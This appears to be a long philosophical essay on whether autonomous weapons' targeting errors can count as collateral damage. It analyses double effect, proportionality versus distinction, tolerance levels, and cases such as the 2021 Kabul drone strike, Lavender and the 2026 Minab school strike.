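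Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that rely on AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They also warned that AI systems fail differently from ordinary software, since a small change in the input can alter the output. Their testimony does not measure how great the danger is. Overall, the evidence gives little support to the claim that machines can already reliably tell fighters from civilians in a contested town. It has much less bearing on narrow tasks, such as detecting a radar's signal.

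### How unreliable is too unreliable

Every weapon fails sometimes, so an error rate above zero can't be enough to make a launch wrong. Often it only raises the price. If a commander knows from good tests that about 1 engagement in 1,000 will hit the wrong thing, he can add the expected deaths to the other costs of the mission and ask whether its purpose is worth them. He may need a more important purpose or a smaller area, and his government should set money aside for the victims. (How to classify those deaths morally is a further question, and so is whether soldiers would do better.)

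A weapon's unreliability defeats the justification for using it, rather than being one more harm to weigh, when so many of its targets would be civilians that the commander can't honestly say he is attacking fighters. An officer who knows that half the people his weapon attacks will be civilians is attacking the population of an area, even if he set the weapon to target only fighters. No exact percentage marks where this begins, but 50% is well past it. Greater military advantage doesn't justify such an attack, because the principle of distinction requires him to direct his attacks at fighters.

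Ignorance of the error rate can have the same effect. If the weapon was tested in different terrain or before a major update, the commander may have no estimate good enough to weigh. Some uncertainty is unavoidable in war, and an army defending a city under attack may reasonably accept more of it than one with time to choose its targets. But a commander who has no idea whether his weapon will be wrong once in 1,000 engagements or once in five can't claim that the expected harm is proportionate, because he has no serious basis for estimating it.

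The worst case matters as well as the average. A hijacked munition with ten minutes of flight left over nearly empty sea may sink one wrong boat. If an enemy could take over thousands of weapons above a city, and nobody could stop the attack, even a small chance of a takeover would weigh heavily against the launch. Armies can reduce the possible harm before they know how likely a hijacking is, by limiting how many weapons they launch together, how far each can fly, and how long it can keep attacking.

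## Whether wrongful deaths count as collateral damage

An officer who knows that his weapon will sometimes kill the wrong person may still think he is entitled to launch it, because armies kill civilians whatever weapons they use. He might argue like this:

1. Every weapon of war sometimes kills civilians.
2. Killing civilians is permissible if the attacker doesn't intend it and the harm is proportionate to the military advantage.
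3. When an autonomous weapon kills a civilian by mistake, nobody intends it.
4. So these deaths are permissible as long as they are proportionate.

The first premise is true, and the third is true of officers who act in good faith. The second leaves out a condition. The law of war and most just war theory permit civilian deaths that are a side effect of an attack on a legitimate target. If a weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter and shoots him, his death does not seem to be a side effect of such an attack. Whether defenders can repair the argument depends mostly on what they count as the attack.

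### Double effect and due care

The condition comes from the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. He held that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life. In its modern form, the doctrine permits an act with a good and a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect and does not use the bad effect to achieve it, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

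The doctrine of double effect may permit a pilot to bomb a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill families next door. It forbids a pilot to bomb the families in order to frighten the workers into staying at home. The two raids might kill the same people and stop the same production, but if the families had left town the night before, the first pilot would be relieved and the second would have no reason to fly.

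Some philosophers deny that intentions affect whether an act is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson found it odd that a pilot should have to look into his own mind to find out whether he may drop a bomb. If she is right, the fact that nobody intends a machine's errors does little to justify them, and anyone defending delegation has to rely on proportionality alone.

Walzer keeps the doctrine but thinks its usual conditions are too easy to satisfy, since a soldier can shell a village without wanting any villager dead. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, he adds that the attacker must try to reduce the danger to civilians and accept risk to himself in doing so. He takes an example from the memoirs of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who cleared cellars in a French village by throwing bombs into them. Richards and his comrades shouted down first in case civilians were hiding there,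 although this would have given any Germans below time to come up shooting. At one cellar they had shouted twice without an answer and were about to pull the pins when they heard a woman's voice.

Walzer's demand should be easier to meet with an autonomous weapon than with a frightened soldier. An army can have a munition circle for a second look or broadcast a warning, because no soldier dies if the enemy shoots it down in the meantime. However, the army will lose some munitions this way, and some targets will escape. An officer who sets the software to fire at the first plausible match, because a second pass would use too much fuel, has not taken due care, even if he sincerely hopes that no civilian gets hurt.

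### Side effects, mistakes and malfunctions

The table shows how a weapon sent against rocket launchers might kill the same farmer in different ways.

| | What happens | What the strike achieves for the officer's side |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage | The weapon destroys a launcher, and the blast kills the farmer nearby | It destroys a launcher |
| Mistaken attack | The software takes the farmer's tractor for a launcher, and the weapon destroys it | Nothing |
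| Malfunction | A fin breaks as the weapon dives at a launcher, and it falls on the farmer's house | Nothing, though it was on course to destroy a launcher |
| Hijacking | An outsider takes over the weapon and sends it at the farmer | Nothing |

Proportionality applies naturally to the collateral death, because the officer can ask whether destroying one launcher is worth the risk to the farmer. In the mistaken attack, there is no military gain to weigh against the driver's death. The weapon destroyed the tractor because the software misclassified it as a target, and the strike had no other purpose to which the death was incidental.

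A mistake isn't a side effect just because it is unintended. The defender may reply that the officer wanted to destroy launchers and had no wish to harm a farmer, which is true and is why nobody should call him a murderer. Military law can excuse a soldier who honestly and reasonably took a civilian for a fighter. But that excuse depends on how carefully he checked and what he could have known, whereas a justification from proportionality depends on how much his side stood to gain. If he checked carelessly, the importance of the battle doesn't make his belief any more reasonable.

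Some malfunctions are closer to collateral damage than mistaken attacks are. Gunners know that a few shells fall short, and they can include those shells in the expected harm of attacking a battery, since every shell was aimed at a legitimate target. The same reasoning applies to the broken fin but not to the weapon whose timer failed, because after its hour ended there was no authorised attack for the harm to be a side effect of.

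### One attack or a hundred

A defender of delegation could argue that proportionality applies to mistaken attacks if the launch counts as the attack and the enemy force in the area counts as its target. The farmer's death would then be a side effect of attacking that force, like a death caused by a stray shell in a barrage.

Legal usage gives this some support. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, without specifying where one attack ends and the next begins. Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, notes that most commentators accept that a single attack can include several targets and a series of uses of force. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack considered as a whole,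 not only of its isolated parts.

Suppose a commander launches a weapon that attacks 100 people on a mountain pass. It kills 90 fighters and 10 civilians it mistook for fighters. Based on tests, he had expected about those numbers.

If the launch counts as the attack, he made one attack on an enemy company. He can compare the 10 civilian deaths with the advantage of destroying the company. If a whole division needs the pass, he may conclude that the deaths were proportionate. Commanders accept similar losses from artillery.

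If each engagement is an attack, he is responsible for 90 attacks on fighters and 10 on civilians. Each attack on a civilian caused a death and brought no advantage, because it did nothing to open the pass, however badly the division needed it.

He could also judge each engagement by what he expected beforehand, a 90% chance of killing a fighter and a 10% chance of killing a civilian. Distinction requires him to direct attacks only at fighters, even if those odds look like another trade and however many fighters he kills per civilian on average. So he has to show that a 90% chance of someone being a fighter is enough to treat them as one, and the value of the pass doesn't help him show that.

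The best reason to choose the launch as the unit is that nobody can weigh anything after it, so a rule that applied only later would guide no one. But if 100 engagements can count as one attack, it is hard to see why a month of launches couldn't, or the whole war, with victory as the advantage. Almost any number of civilian deaths might look proportionate to victory. The protocol prevents one form of this grouping by forbidding bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as one.

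The people who die also have different complaints. A farmer dying beside a destroyed launcher could say that the commander knew civilians were near and fired anyway. The commander can answer, perhaps truthfully, that the launcher was about to fire on a city. A farmer whom the weapon misidentified as a fighter could say that a closer look would have shown he wasn't one. The commander can't answer him by citing the 90 fighters, because their deaths don't explain why the weapon attacked him.

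A commander can therefore assess proportionality for a launch as a whole, by reasonably estimating its total side effects and comparing them with its total advantage. But he must apply distinction to each person or object the weapon will attack, and he can do that at launch only if he has good grounds to believe that anything that triggers the weapon will be a legitimate target.

### What the framing costs the launch argument

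If the commander's decision to launch covers each of the 90 fighters on the pass, as the launch argument implies, it is difficult to exclude the 10 civilians. He did the same thing in all 100 cases, he knew nothing that distinguished the fighters from the civilians, and the software ran the same calculation each time. If he claims the machine's selections as his decisions, he claims the wrong ones too. He would then have decided on ten attacks on civilians, and their deaths would not be side effects of attacks on other targets.

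The commander can deny that he meant to kill civilians by saying that he decided only to attack fighters, just as the officer whose weapon destroyed a bulldozer had decided only to attack tanks. Likewise, an archer who means to hit with all ten arrows but misses with one misses by accident.

But the archer chose the target for every arrow, whereas the commander chose a description and the software selected which people to shoot at, correctly in 90 cases and wrongly in 10. If the wrong selections were not the commander's particular decisions, neither were the correct ones. A defender who calls the errors side effects can therefore still say that a person decided to kill, but can no longer say that the launch left nothing important for the machine to determine.

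### How certain an attacker must be

If distinction applies to each engagement, the commander needs to know how likely a target must be to be a fighter. Article 36 restates the legal rule that an attacker must presume a person is protected if there is doubt about whether he is a legitimate target. But there is nearly always some doubt in war, so the rule can't require a soldier to be certain.

In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), the legal scholar Adil Haque argues that a soldier must reasonably believe that the person in front of him is a fighter before shooting, and that the importance of the mission can't make up for the lack of that belief. He rejects the view that the required certainty falls as the military stakes rise, under which a soldier might shoot a man who is probably a civilian if the man would be dangerous enough as a fighter.

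The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Sparing Civilians* (2015) that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, given the killer's evidence, that the victim was innocent. On this view, a soldier who mistakenly kills a shepherd when little better than guessing that he is a combatant wrongs him more seriously than a soldier who was 99% sure.

An average error rate can hide this difference. Suppose that in 80 of the 100 engagements on the pass, the software's evidence made it 99% likely that the target was a fighter. In the other 20, perhaps because of dusk or distance, the likelihood was 54%. The expected number of civilians among the targets is (80 × 0.01) + (20 × 0.46) = 0.8 + 9.2 = 10. The weapon has the 10% error rate that the tests predicted, but nearly all the expected errors come from the 20 engagements in which the target was only slightly more likely than not to be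 a fighter.

The commander could set the software to hold fire in those 20 cases. He would then expect to kill about one civilian instead of ten, and about 11 fighters would escape. Haque's standard would surely rule out most of the 20 shots. Walzer's demand would too, unless sparing nine civilians doesn't justify letting 11 fighters escape. A commander who knows only that the weapon is right 90% of the time can't see that he has this choice. He needs to know how the errors are distributed, and the designers need to give him a way to act on that information.

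A commander can also make errors rarer by ordering civilians out of an area before the launch. Article 36 warns that people who then turn up inside may have to show that they are not targets, although the law puts that burden on the attacker. Those who stay behind are often old or sick, or never heard the order. If the commander counts everyone still there as a fighter, he makes his error rate look lower without sparing anyone.

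### Hijacked weapons

If a hijacker uses an officer's weapon to kill a farmer, the hijacker is the attacker, so the death is neither collateral damage from an attack by the officer nor the result of a mistaken one.

The officer still has duties. If a man leaves a loaded gun on the seat of an unlocked car and a thief shoots someone with it, the thief is guilty of the killing, but the owner wronged the victim by leaving the gun there. An army that launches weapons which outsiders can take over has a similar duty to secure them. If it still loses control of a weapon, it should warn the people below and try to destroy the weapon.

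An officer should also count the risk of hijacking when he decides whether to launch, because deaths caused by a hijacked weapon matter as much as any others. But he should not treat that risk as ordinary collateral damage, which a large enough military advantage can outweigh. He can often reduce the risk easily, for example by waiting a day for a software repair. If he had time to wait, the importance of the target doesn't excuse him for leaving a known weakness unrepaired.

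If an enemy only deceives the sensors, the weapon still applies the officer's rule, so the attack is a mistake and the enemy shares the guilt for it. The officer's share depends on whether he should have expected the deception.

### A tolerated failure rate

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without calling the wrongful deaths collateral damage. Their argument starts from engineering, where a product such as a bridge has a required degree of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. If a once-in-300-years rain washes the bridge away, nobody is to blame for the deaths if making it strong enough would have wasted resources needed elsewhere. For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product is reliable enough. One patient's hallucinations after taking a malaria drug don't show that the drug is unacceptable, because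 the acceptable rate might be 1 patient in 1,000.

They think the same reasoning could make it permissible to use a weapon that attacks, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. They don't deny that attacking the non-combatant goes against that person's claim not to be attacked. Following Thomson, they say an act *infringes* a right if it goes against it, and *violates* the right only if the act is also impermissible. An attack outside the tolerance level, one that the required reliability could not have prevented, would infringe the victim's right without violating it. Nobody would be to blame, though somebody might owe compensation.

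The answer then depends on what the tolerance level should be. Simpson and Müller reject the view that whatever saves the most lives is fair. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
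| Raise some people's risk to lower the others' | 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people, 1 in 19 million for the rest | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

Fewer people die under the third policy than under the second, but the third exposes a million people to five times their original danger for the benefit of others. The fourth leaves some people safer than others, but nobody is worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like the fourth policy. The weapons remove the risk to the soldiers of the side that uses them, and if they also reduce the risk to civilians on the other side, those civilians have no reason to object.

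They therefore require that the weapons expose the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and to as little risk as is technologically feasible. An army may not make civilians less safe to protect its own soldiers. Whether machines err less than soldiers is a separate question. Simpson and Müller expect some weapons to qualify, such as ones that patrol a border and attack only armoured vehicles and artillery. They also accept that a weapon that meets both conditions could still be unjustified, for example because it might make governments too ready to go to war.

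Their approach has a clear advantage over the collateral-damage framing because the military value of a mission doesn't affect how many wrongful deaths are acceptable. But the average risk to a group can hide the same unfairness they object to in the third policy. Suppose an all-human force exposes each of 100,000 civilians to a 0.1% risk of death, killing about 100. An autonomous weapon would kill about 40, but 30 of them would be among 1,000 labourers whose long tools the software can mistake for rifles. Each labourer's risk would rise from 0.1% to 3%, even though the average risk to civilians would fall. The labourers could reasonably object, and to be fair to them the first condition would have to hold for each recognisable group, not just for civilians on average.

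There is also a problem with the baseline. Simpson and Müller compare the weapon to a dam that protects villagers from floods but might itself collapse. The villagers gain if a collapse is less likely to drown them than the floods were. Unlike a flood, however, an attack by soldiers is something an army can choose not to carry out. If the army would not have sent soldiers, the civilians were safer before the autonomous weapon existed, even if an attack by soldiers would have been worse for them.

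Like an accuracy figure, a tolerance level for a type of weapon is a poor guide to a particular launch, because the share of civilians among the targets depends on where the weapon is used. Simpson and Müller partly allow for this by blaming commanders for deaths that result from using a weapon outside its approved conditions. Regulators would have to define those conditions by the people present as well as the weather and terrain.

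### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber attacked crowds at Kabul airport, an American drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota it had followed for about eight hours. The Americans believed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing another bombing. He worked for a US-based aid organisation, and what the Americans took for explosives were probably containers of water. The missile killed ten people, including Ahmadi and seven children.

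People watched the car, discussed it and chose to destroy it, with no autonomous weapon involved. The strike therefore followed a particular decision in the full sense, but as with the Patriot shootdowns, that did not prevent a mistaken attack.

It also shows how one missile can cause deaths of different kinds. The Americans aimed at Ahmadi, so his death resulted from a mistaken attack and no advantage could make it proportionate. They did not aim at the children, whose deaths would have been collateral damage if Ahmadi had really been carrying a bomb to the airport, where an earlier bomb had killed more than 180 people. A defender could then at least have argued that the children's deaths were proportionate. Because he had no bomb, their deaths served no purpose either, and none of the ten deaths could be justified.

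Within three weeks, the American general in charge called the strike a tragic mistake. The Air Force's inspector general later found no violation of the law of war, and blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. These findings address whether the people involved acted reasonably given what they believed, which is the right question about a mistaken attack. Calling the deaths collateral damage would have drawn attention to the value of the target instead of the failure, over eight hours, to find out who he was.

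### Lavender's reported error rate

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the army adopted the list widely after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct. The people wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and men who shared a militant's name.

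The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The 10% figure comes from anonymous officers' account of a check the army has never published, so it should not be treated as a measured error rate.

If the 10% figure was right for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly, though the army did not attack everyone on it. Accepting that error rate in advance means judging the campaign as a whole and treating harm to people wrongly listed as an acceptable part of it. Yet even by the sources' account, a person approved each strike. Each approval, however hurried, was a decision to attack one man, and the relevant question was whether there was enough evidence that he was a fighter.

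The same sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which the army denied. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the marked man and 15 bystanders, and ten of the marked men are not militants. The army would count all 1,500 bystanders as collateral damage, but 150 of them would have died in strikes on men who were not legitimate targets. An estimate of proportionality that assumes every marked man is a militant leaves out the wrongful deaths of those ten men and the fact that the strikes that killed the 150 bystanders brought no military advantage.

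### The school in Minab

Reports differ on how many people died when two Tomahawk missiles hit the elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026. The UN mission counted 157 dead, while the International Commission of Jurists (2026) reported at least 175. Early on, TimesLIVE (2026) reported a statement by UN experts that more than 160 children had died. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

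The strike counts as a mistaken attack on a civilian object. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to a targeting mistake, and that officers had created the coordinates from outdated data. The missiles hit the building the officers had chosen, and destroying a school brought no military advantage to weigh against the children's deaths. Investigators would have had to weigh those deaths against the value of the naval base next door if the missiles had been aimed at the base and the blast had reached the school.

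AI's contribution is less clear. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials who blamed human analysts. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the military compiled over decades, and that comparing satellite images by computer might have revealed the new walls and separate entrance. The later accounts agree that the error began in human records. According to The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the database used to develop targets.

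However, the officials involved in the investigation also described an overreliance on AI. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that some staff at the command that conducted the strike expected Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, to notice old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that nothing reported so far establishes that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders who reviewed the target all relied on the same wrong classification. The Pentagon's full report might settle the matter, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on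 Iran school strike past November midterms* says that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections.

Minab also shows what can go wrong when too many strikes are judged as one attack. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If the school had been the only mistake, the error rate would have been below 0.1%, a hundredth of the rate on the mountain pass. An officer who judged the whole day as one attack could call that an excellent result, even though the one error killed more than 120 children, because the error rate counts wrong targets and not the people killed.

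The more useful question is what the attackers failed to check. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The military had also cut the command's civilian harm reduction team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The officers could easily have met Walzer's demand by postponing one target among 1,000 while somebody looked at a recent photograph.

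A UN fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the finding. The mission's charge does not require that anyone wanted to kill schoolchildren, and the value of the other targets is no defense against it. If the accounts of the investigation are right, the attackers had the means to learn that the building was a school and did not use them.

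## Whether fewer wrongful deaths would justify delegation

People chose the school in Minab, just as they chose the car in Kabul. A defender of autonomous weapons can accept that machines will sometimes attack the wrong people and still ask whether soldiers do any better. His argument is comparative:

1. Soldiers who carry out a certain task kill some people wrongfully.
2. A machine that carried out the same task would kill fewer people wrongfully.
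3. If an army can do a task in two ways, it should choose the way that wrongs fewer people, unless there is some other strong objection to it.
4. So the army may delegate the task to the machine, and perhaps it must.

This argument does not depend on the launch argument. A defender can admit that the machine determines who dies, as long as it causes fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers would. But the defender has to assume that the army would carry out the task even without the machine. If it wouldn't, the number of people its soldiers would have killed is irrelevant.

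### Arkin's case

The best-known version of this argument comes from Ronald Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, software that blocks unlawful attacks. In a statement published by The World (2013), he says his research assumes that war is inevitable and that armies will eventually use autonomous systems to fight it. He adds that battles now often move too fast for people to make fully informed, rational decisions about lethal force. He therefore measures machines against soldiers in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, arguing that even an imperfect machine could reduce civilian casualties by doing better than they do. In a lecture, *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant* (2016), he said that this could lead to a "moral imperative" to use such machines, but warned against deploying them hastily.

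*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay that builds on Arkin's work, gives another reason why a machine might do better, besides its lack of fear, fatigue and anger: it has no life to protect. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may have to shoot before he knows what the man is taking out, but a robot can wait, because if the man pulls out a pistol, the army loses only a machine.

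Fear and anger explain only some wrongful killing. *Crimes of Dispassion* notes that colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide involved systematic violence. A machine without anger would also carry out a cruel order without reluctance. Bogosian replies that the people who carried out the worst massacres seldom refused either, and that many added brutality of their own. That may be true, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to do better under a government that wants a massacre.

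The essay's main example is the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. A drone with Arkin's software would normally have had the hospital's coordinates on its no-strike list and would not have attacked unless a person overrode it. But the American military found that the aircraft's crew had taken off without the no-strike list, and a drone launched in the same hurry might have lacked it too. Engineers could also put the same block on a gun that people aim, which would have protected the hospital without any delegation.

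### Evidence about soldiers

Arkin relies mainly on a survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq, which the Army Surgeon General's office reported in November 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved to be treated with dignity and respect. These figures are alarming, and some respondents probably hid what they had done. But neither figure measures how often soldiers kill the wrong person, and a machine that avoided this kind of mistreatment might still kill more civilians than soldiers do.

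The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 is a clearer case of human error. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was an Iranian fighter descending towards them. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, and the plane's transponder was sending a civilian code. The Navy's investigation suggested that stress had led the crew to distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

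Software that acted on its own data would not have made that mistake. It might still have fired, depending on its rules, because the airliner was flying towards a warship during a skirmish and its crew did not answer warnings. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made almost the opposite error by believing software that was wrong. We can't tell from two cases which kind of error is more common.

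*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake Ramos made in August 2009, when his Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to shoot, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one of them nearly lost his eyesight.

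Arkin might treat this as a reason to hand such decisions to machines. Ramos would have welcomed software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions, but he concludes that a person should make the decision in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers can use context to judge which, whereas software only compares pixels with learned patterns. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

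His own case gives limited support to either conclusion. Human judgement failed, although he had experienced men and several sources of information. But he writes that every input pointed the same way, so software with the same inputs might have produced the same result.

In *Keep the Human in the Loop*, Reed is less confident about human judgement. In Iraq in 2009 he held a machine gun through a twenty-minute firefight, with a house full of women and children in his sector, and never fired. He later served in Ukraine in a unit that, according to one former member, shot bound prisoners. These stories suggest a problem with using the average soldier as the standard, because a machine that outperformed the average would replace the soldiers who hold their fire as well as those who shoot prisoners.

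### The soldier with the same equipment

The choice between a machine and an unaided soldier also leaves out a third option, giving the soldier the machine's sensors and software. Suppose a weapon fires only if both the soldier and the software approve. Faced with the same people, this weapon can't make more mistaken attacks than the software would alone, however tired or angry the soldier is. If he catches even a few of the software's errors, they will make fewer mistaken attacks together than the software would alone.

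MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, worries that a "clumsy human operator" could make a precise weapon less discriminating. An operator who can only refuse attacks can't do that, but he can stop attacks that should go ahead. The case for removing him depends on how much harm his refusals and delays cause. They can be very harmful when missiles are approaching a ship, or when jamming cuts the connection to a weapon defending a town. He may also approve whatever the software recommends, a tendency known as automation bias, which adds delay without preventing errors. But if there is time for a real check, the machine's superiority to an unaided soldier is a reason to give soldiers better equipment, not yet to remove them from the decision.

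MacIntosh would say that this gives too much importance to who makes the decision. He thinks what matters is "meaningful moral control", meaning that the right thing happens. He argues that we would choose a good robot that would kill only those who deserve it over a bad human who would kill an innocent person. We surely would, but he stipulates that the robot is better, which is what defenders of the comparative argument have to show. He also leaves out the option of a good human with the robot's equipment.

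### Weapons that nobody can recall

MacIntosh goes further and defends some weapons that nobody can or will call back. A commander may expect to understand the situation best at launch and to be confused or overly squeamish later. A recall link may let an enemy hack the weapon. A threat may deter an enemy only if the enemy knows that nobody will back down. MacIntosh assumes that the weapon's user maximises moral expected utility, meaning she multiplies the moral value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total.

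We can apply this to a recall link by counting only lives. Let *r* be the chance that something changes after launch so that a recall would save *S* lives. Let *w* be the chance of a mistaken recall that costs *L* lives, and *h* the chance that an enemy uses the link to take over the weapon and kill *K* people. The link is worth having if

*rS* > *wL* + *hK*.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a recall would save four people, a 2% chance that a mistaken recall would lead to five deaths, and a 0.1% chance that a hijacking would kill 50 people. On average, the recall link would save 0.2 lives and lose 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so it is worth having. If the chance of hijacking is 0.5%, the average loss rises to 0.35 lives and the weapon is safer without the link. If the link can carry only an order to stop, the chance of hijacking is zero, though an enemy could raise the chance of a mistaken recall.

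MacIntosh is therefore right that a recall link is sometimes a bad idea. But *r* is almost zero for a shell and grows during a long flight, as the commander's information gets older. The delay between decision and strike can therefore change whether a recall link is a good idea, even if, as MacIntosh says, a weapon that strikes seconds after the decision differs only in degree from one that strikes years later. He accepts that new facts can oblige a commander to reconsider, and he thinks the mistake with landmines was to lay them without any plan for deactivating them.

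His argument about threats doesn't depend on machines making fewer mistakes. A weapon that nobody can recall may save many lives if the threat works, but if the threat fails, the weapon will carry out an attack that may no longer achieve anything.

### Sparing soldiers

The philosopher Erich Riesen needs a weaker premise than Arkin does. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, he starts from Bradley Strawser's principle that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. Strawser used it in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones in just wars. Riesen extends it to the risk of psychological harm and the moral risk of becoming guilty of a wrongful killing. He argues that if an autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war as well as a piloted drone does on average, there would be strong reasons to use it, because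 it would spare pilots these risks. He offers this as an argument against a ban but doesn't claim that it outweighs every objection.

A pilot in Nevada is already safe from most enemies, so the argument depends mainly on the other two risks. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) cites research that found similar rates of post-traumatic stress disorder in drone pilots and pilots in the cockpit. This supports Riesen's view that distance alone doesn't protect people, but it doesn't show that taking the decision away from them would. *Conscientious Centaurs* raises the possibility that working in teams with such machines causes moral injury in new ways.

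Riesen also argues that it is better to spread guilt over many people, because the badness of guilt grows faster than its amount. If the badness were the square of the amount, 100 units on one person would count as 10,000, while one unit on each of 100 people would count as 100. But guilt may not divide this way. Riesen imagines a panel of eleven people voting on a drone strike. If they all vote for a strike that they should know is wrong, each may be as guilty as a lone commander would have been.

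His requirement that the weapon perform as well as a piloted one at least ensures that protecting soldiers does not put civilians at greater risk. Bogosian is more willing to accept that risk. He writes that the number of soldiers saved could easily outweigh an increase in accidents, and supports this with an estimate about the Phalanx naval gun.

Bogosian counts two people whom the Phalanx gun has killed in accidents. He compares this with deaths on four American ships that carried the gun and suffered fatal incidents between 1987 and 2017: a missile strike, a suicide bombing and two collisions. Of about 1,000 crew members, 71 died. Replacing the ships' nine Phalanx guns with 18 manual turrets would have required 36 more sailors. At the same death rate, about 2.6 of them would have died (36 × 0.071). Since this is more than two, Bogosian concludes that Phalanx probably reduced accidental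 deaths.

The arithmetic is correct, but the margin is only about half a death. If nine manual turrets had been enough, the ships would have needed 18 more sailors and the expected deaths would have fallen to 1.3, fewer than with Phalanx. One accidental death missing from his count would also reverse the result. He assumes that gun crews would have died at the same rate as the rest of the crew, although a collision might kill people below deck and spare those in a turret. Other omissions favour his conclusion, since he counts no accidents with manual guns and no deaths in foreign navies that use Phalanx. He also ignores whether one gun would have stopped more missiles than the other, which matters more than the size of its crew.

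The estimate illustrates how automation can save lives simply by keeping people out of a dangerous place, but it is not evidence of how many civilians a weapon would attack in a town.

Suppose an army replaces a patrol with a weapon, which saves five soldiers but causes two more mistaken attacks on farmers. Fewer people die overall, but the army itself kills the farmers, who gain nothing, whereas the enemy would have killed the soldiers. Simpson and Müller's rule against making civilians less safe to protect soldiers forbids this, and so does Walzer's demand that soldiers accept some risk to spare civilians. Saving soldiers is a good reason to choose a weapon only if it is no more dangerous to civilians than the alternative.

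An army whose soldiers are out of danger could also take more care to protect civilians. Riesen argues that because the destruction of a machine is not in itself a moral harm, we can require greater certainty about a target before a machine attacks, or have it use non-lethal force where soldiers would have to kill. This would be a large gain, but he admits that remotely piloted vehicles offer the same benefit.

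### Whether cheaper force means more force

The comparison changes if an army attacks more often because it no longer risks its own soldiers. If a weapon halves the wrongful deaths in each attack but the army makes twice as many attacks, the total number of wrongful deaths stays the same.

Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, expects autonomous weapons to reduce war crimes and deaths on all sides, and thinks their recordings will help prosecutors. The harms he lists are poor judgement, wars that are politically easier to start, and long low-level conflicts that are easier to sustain. He admits that the overall result is hard to estimate, but thinks any increase in the probability of war will be temporary, because the risk falls again once the other side has the weapons. He also expects bad consequences if the weapons become cheap and easy to obtain.

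Müller answers part of the worry that autonomous weapons would lead to more wars by saying that remotely controlled weapons already have this effect, and that the difference "currently looks minimal". But remote control also already provides much of the benefit to soldiers, because it keeps them away from the fighting, and piloted drones can make recordings too. His case for autonomy therefore depends largely on machines making better decisions than pilots.

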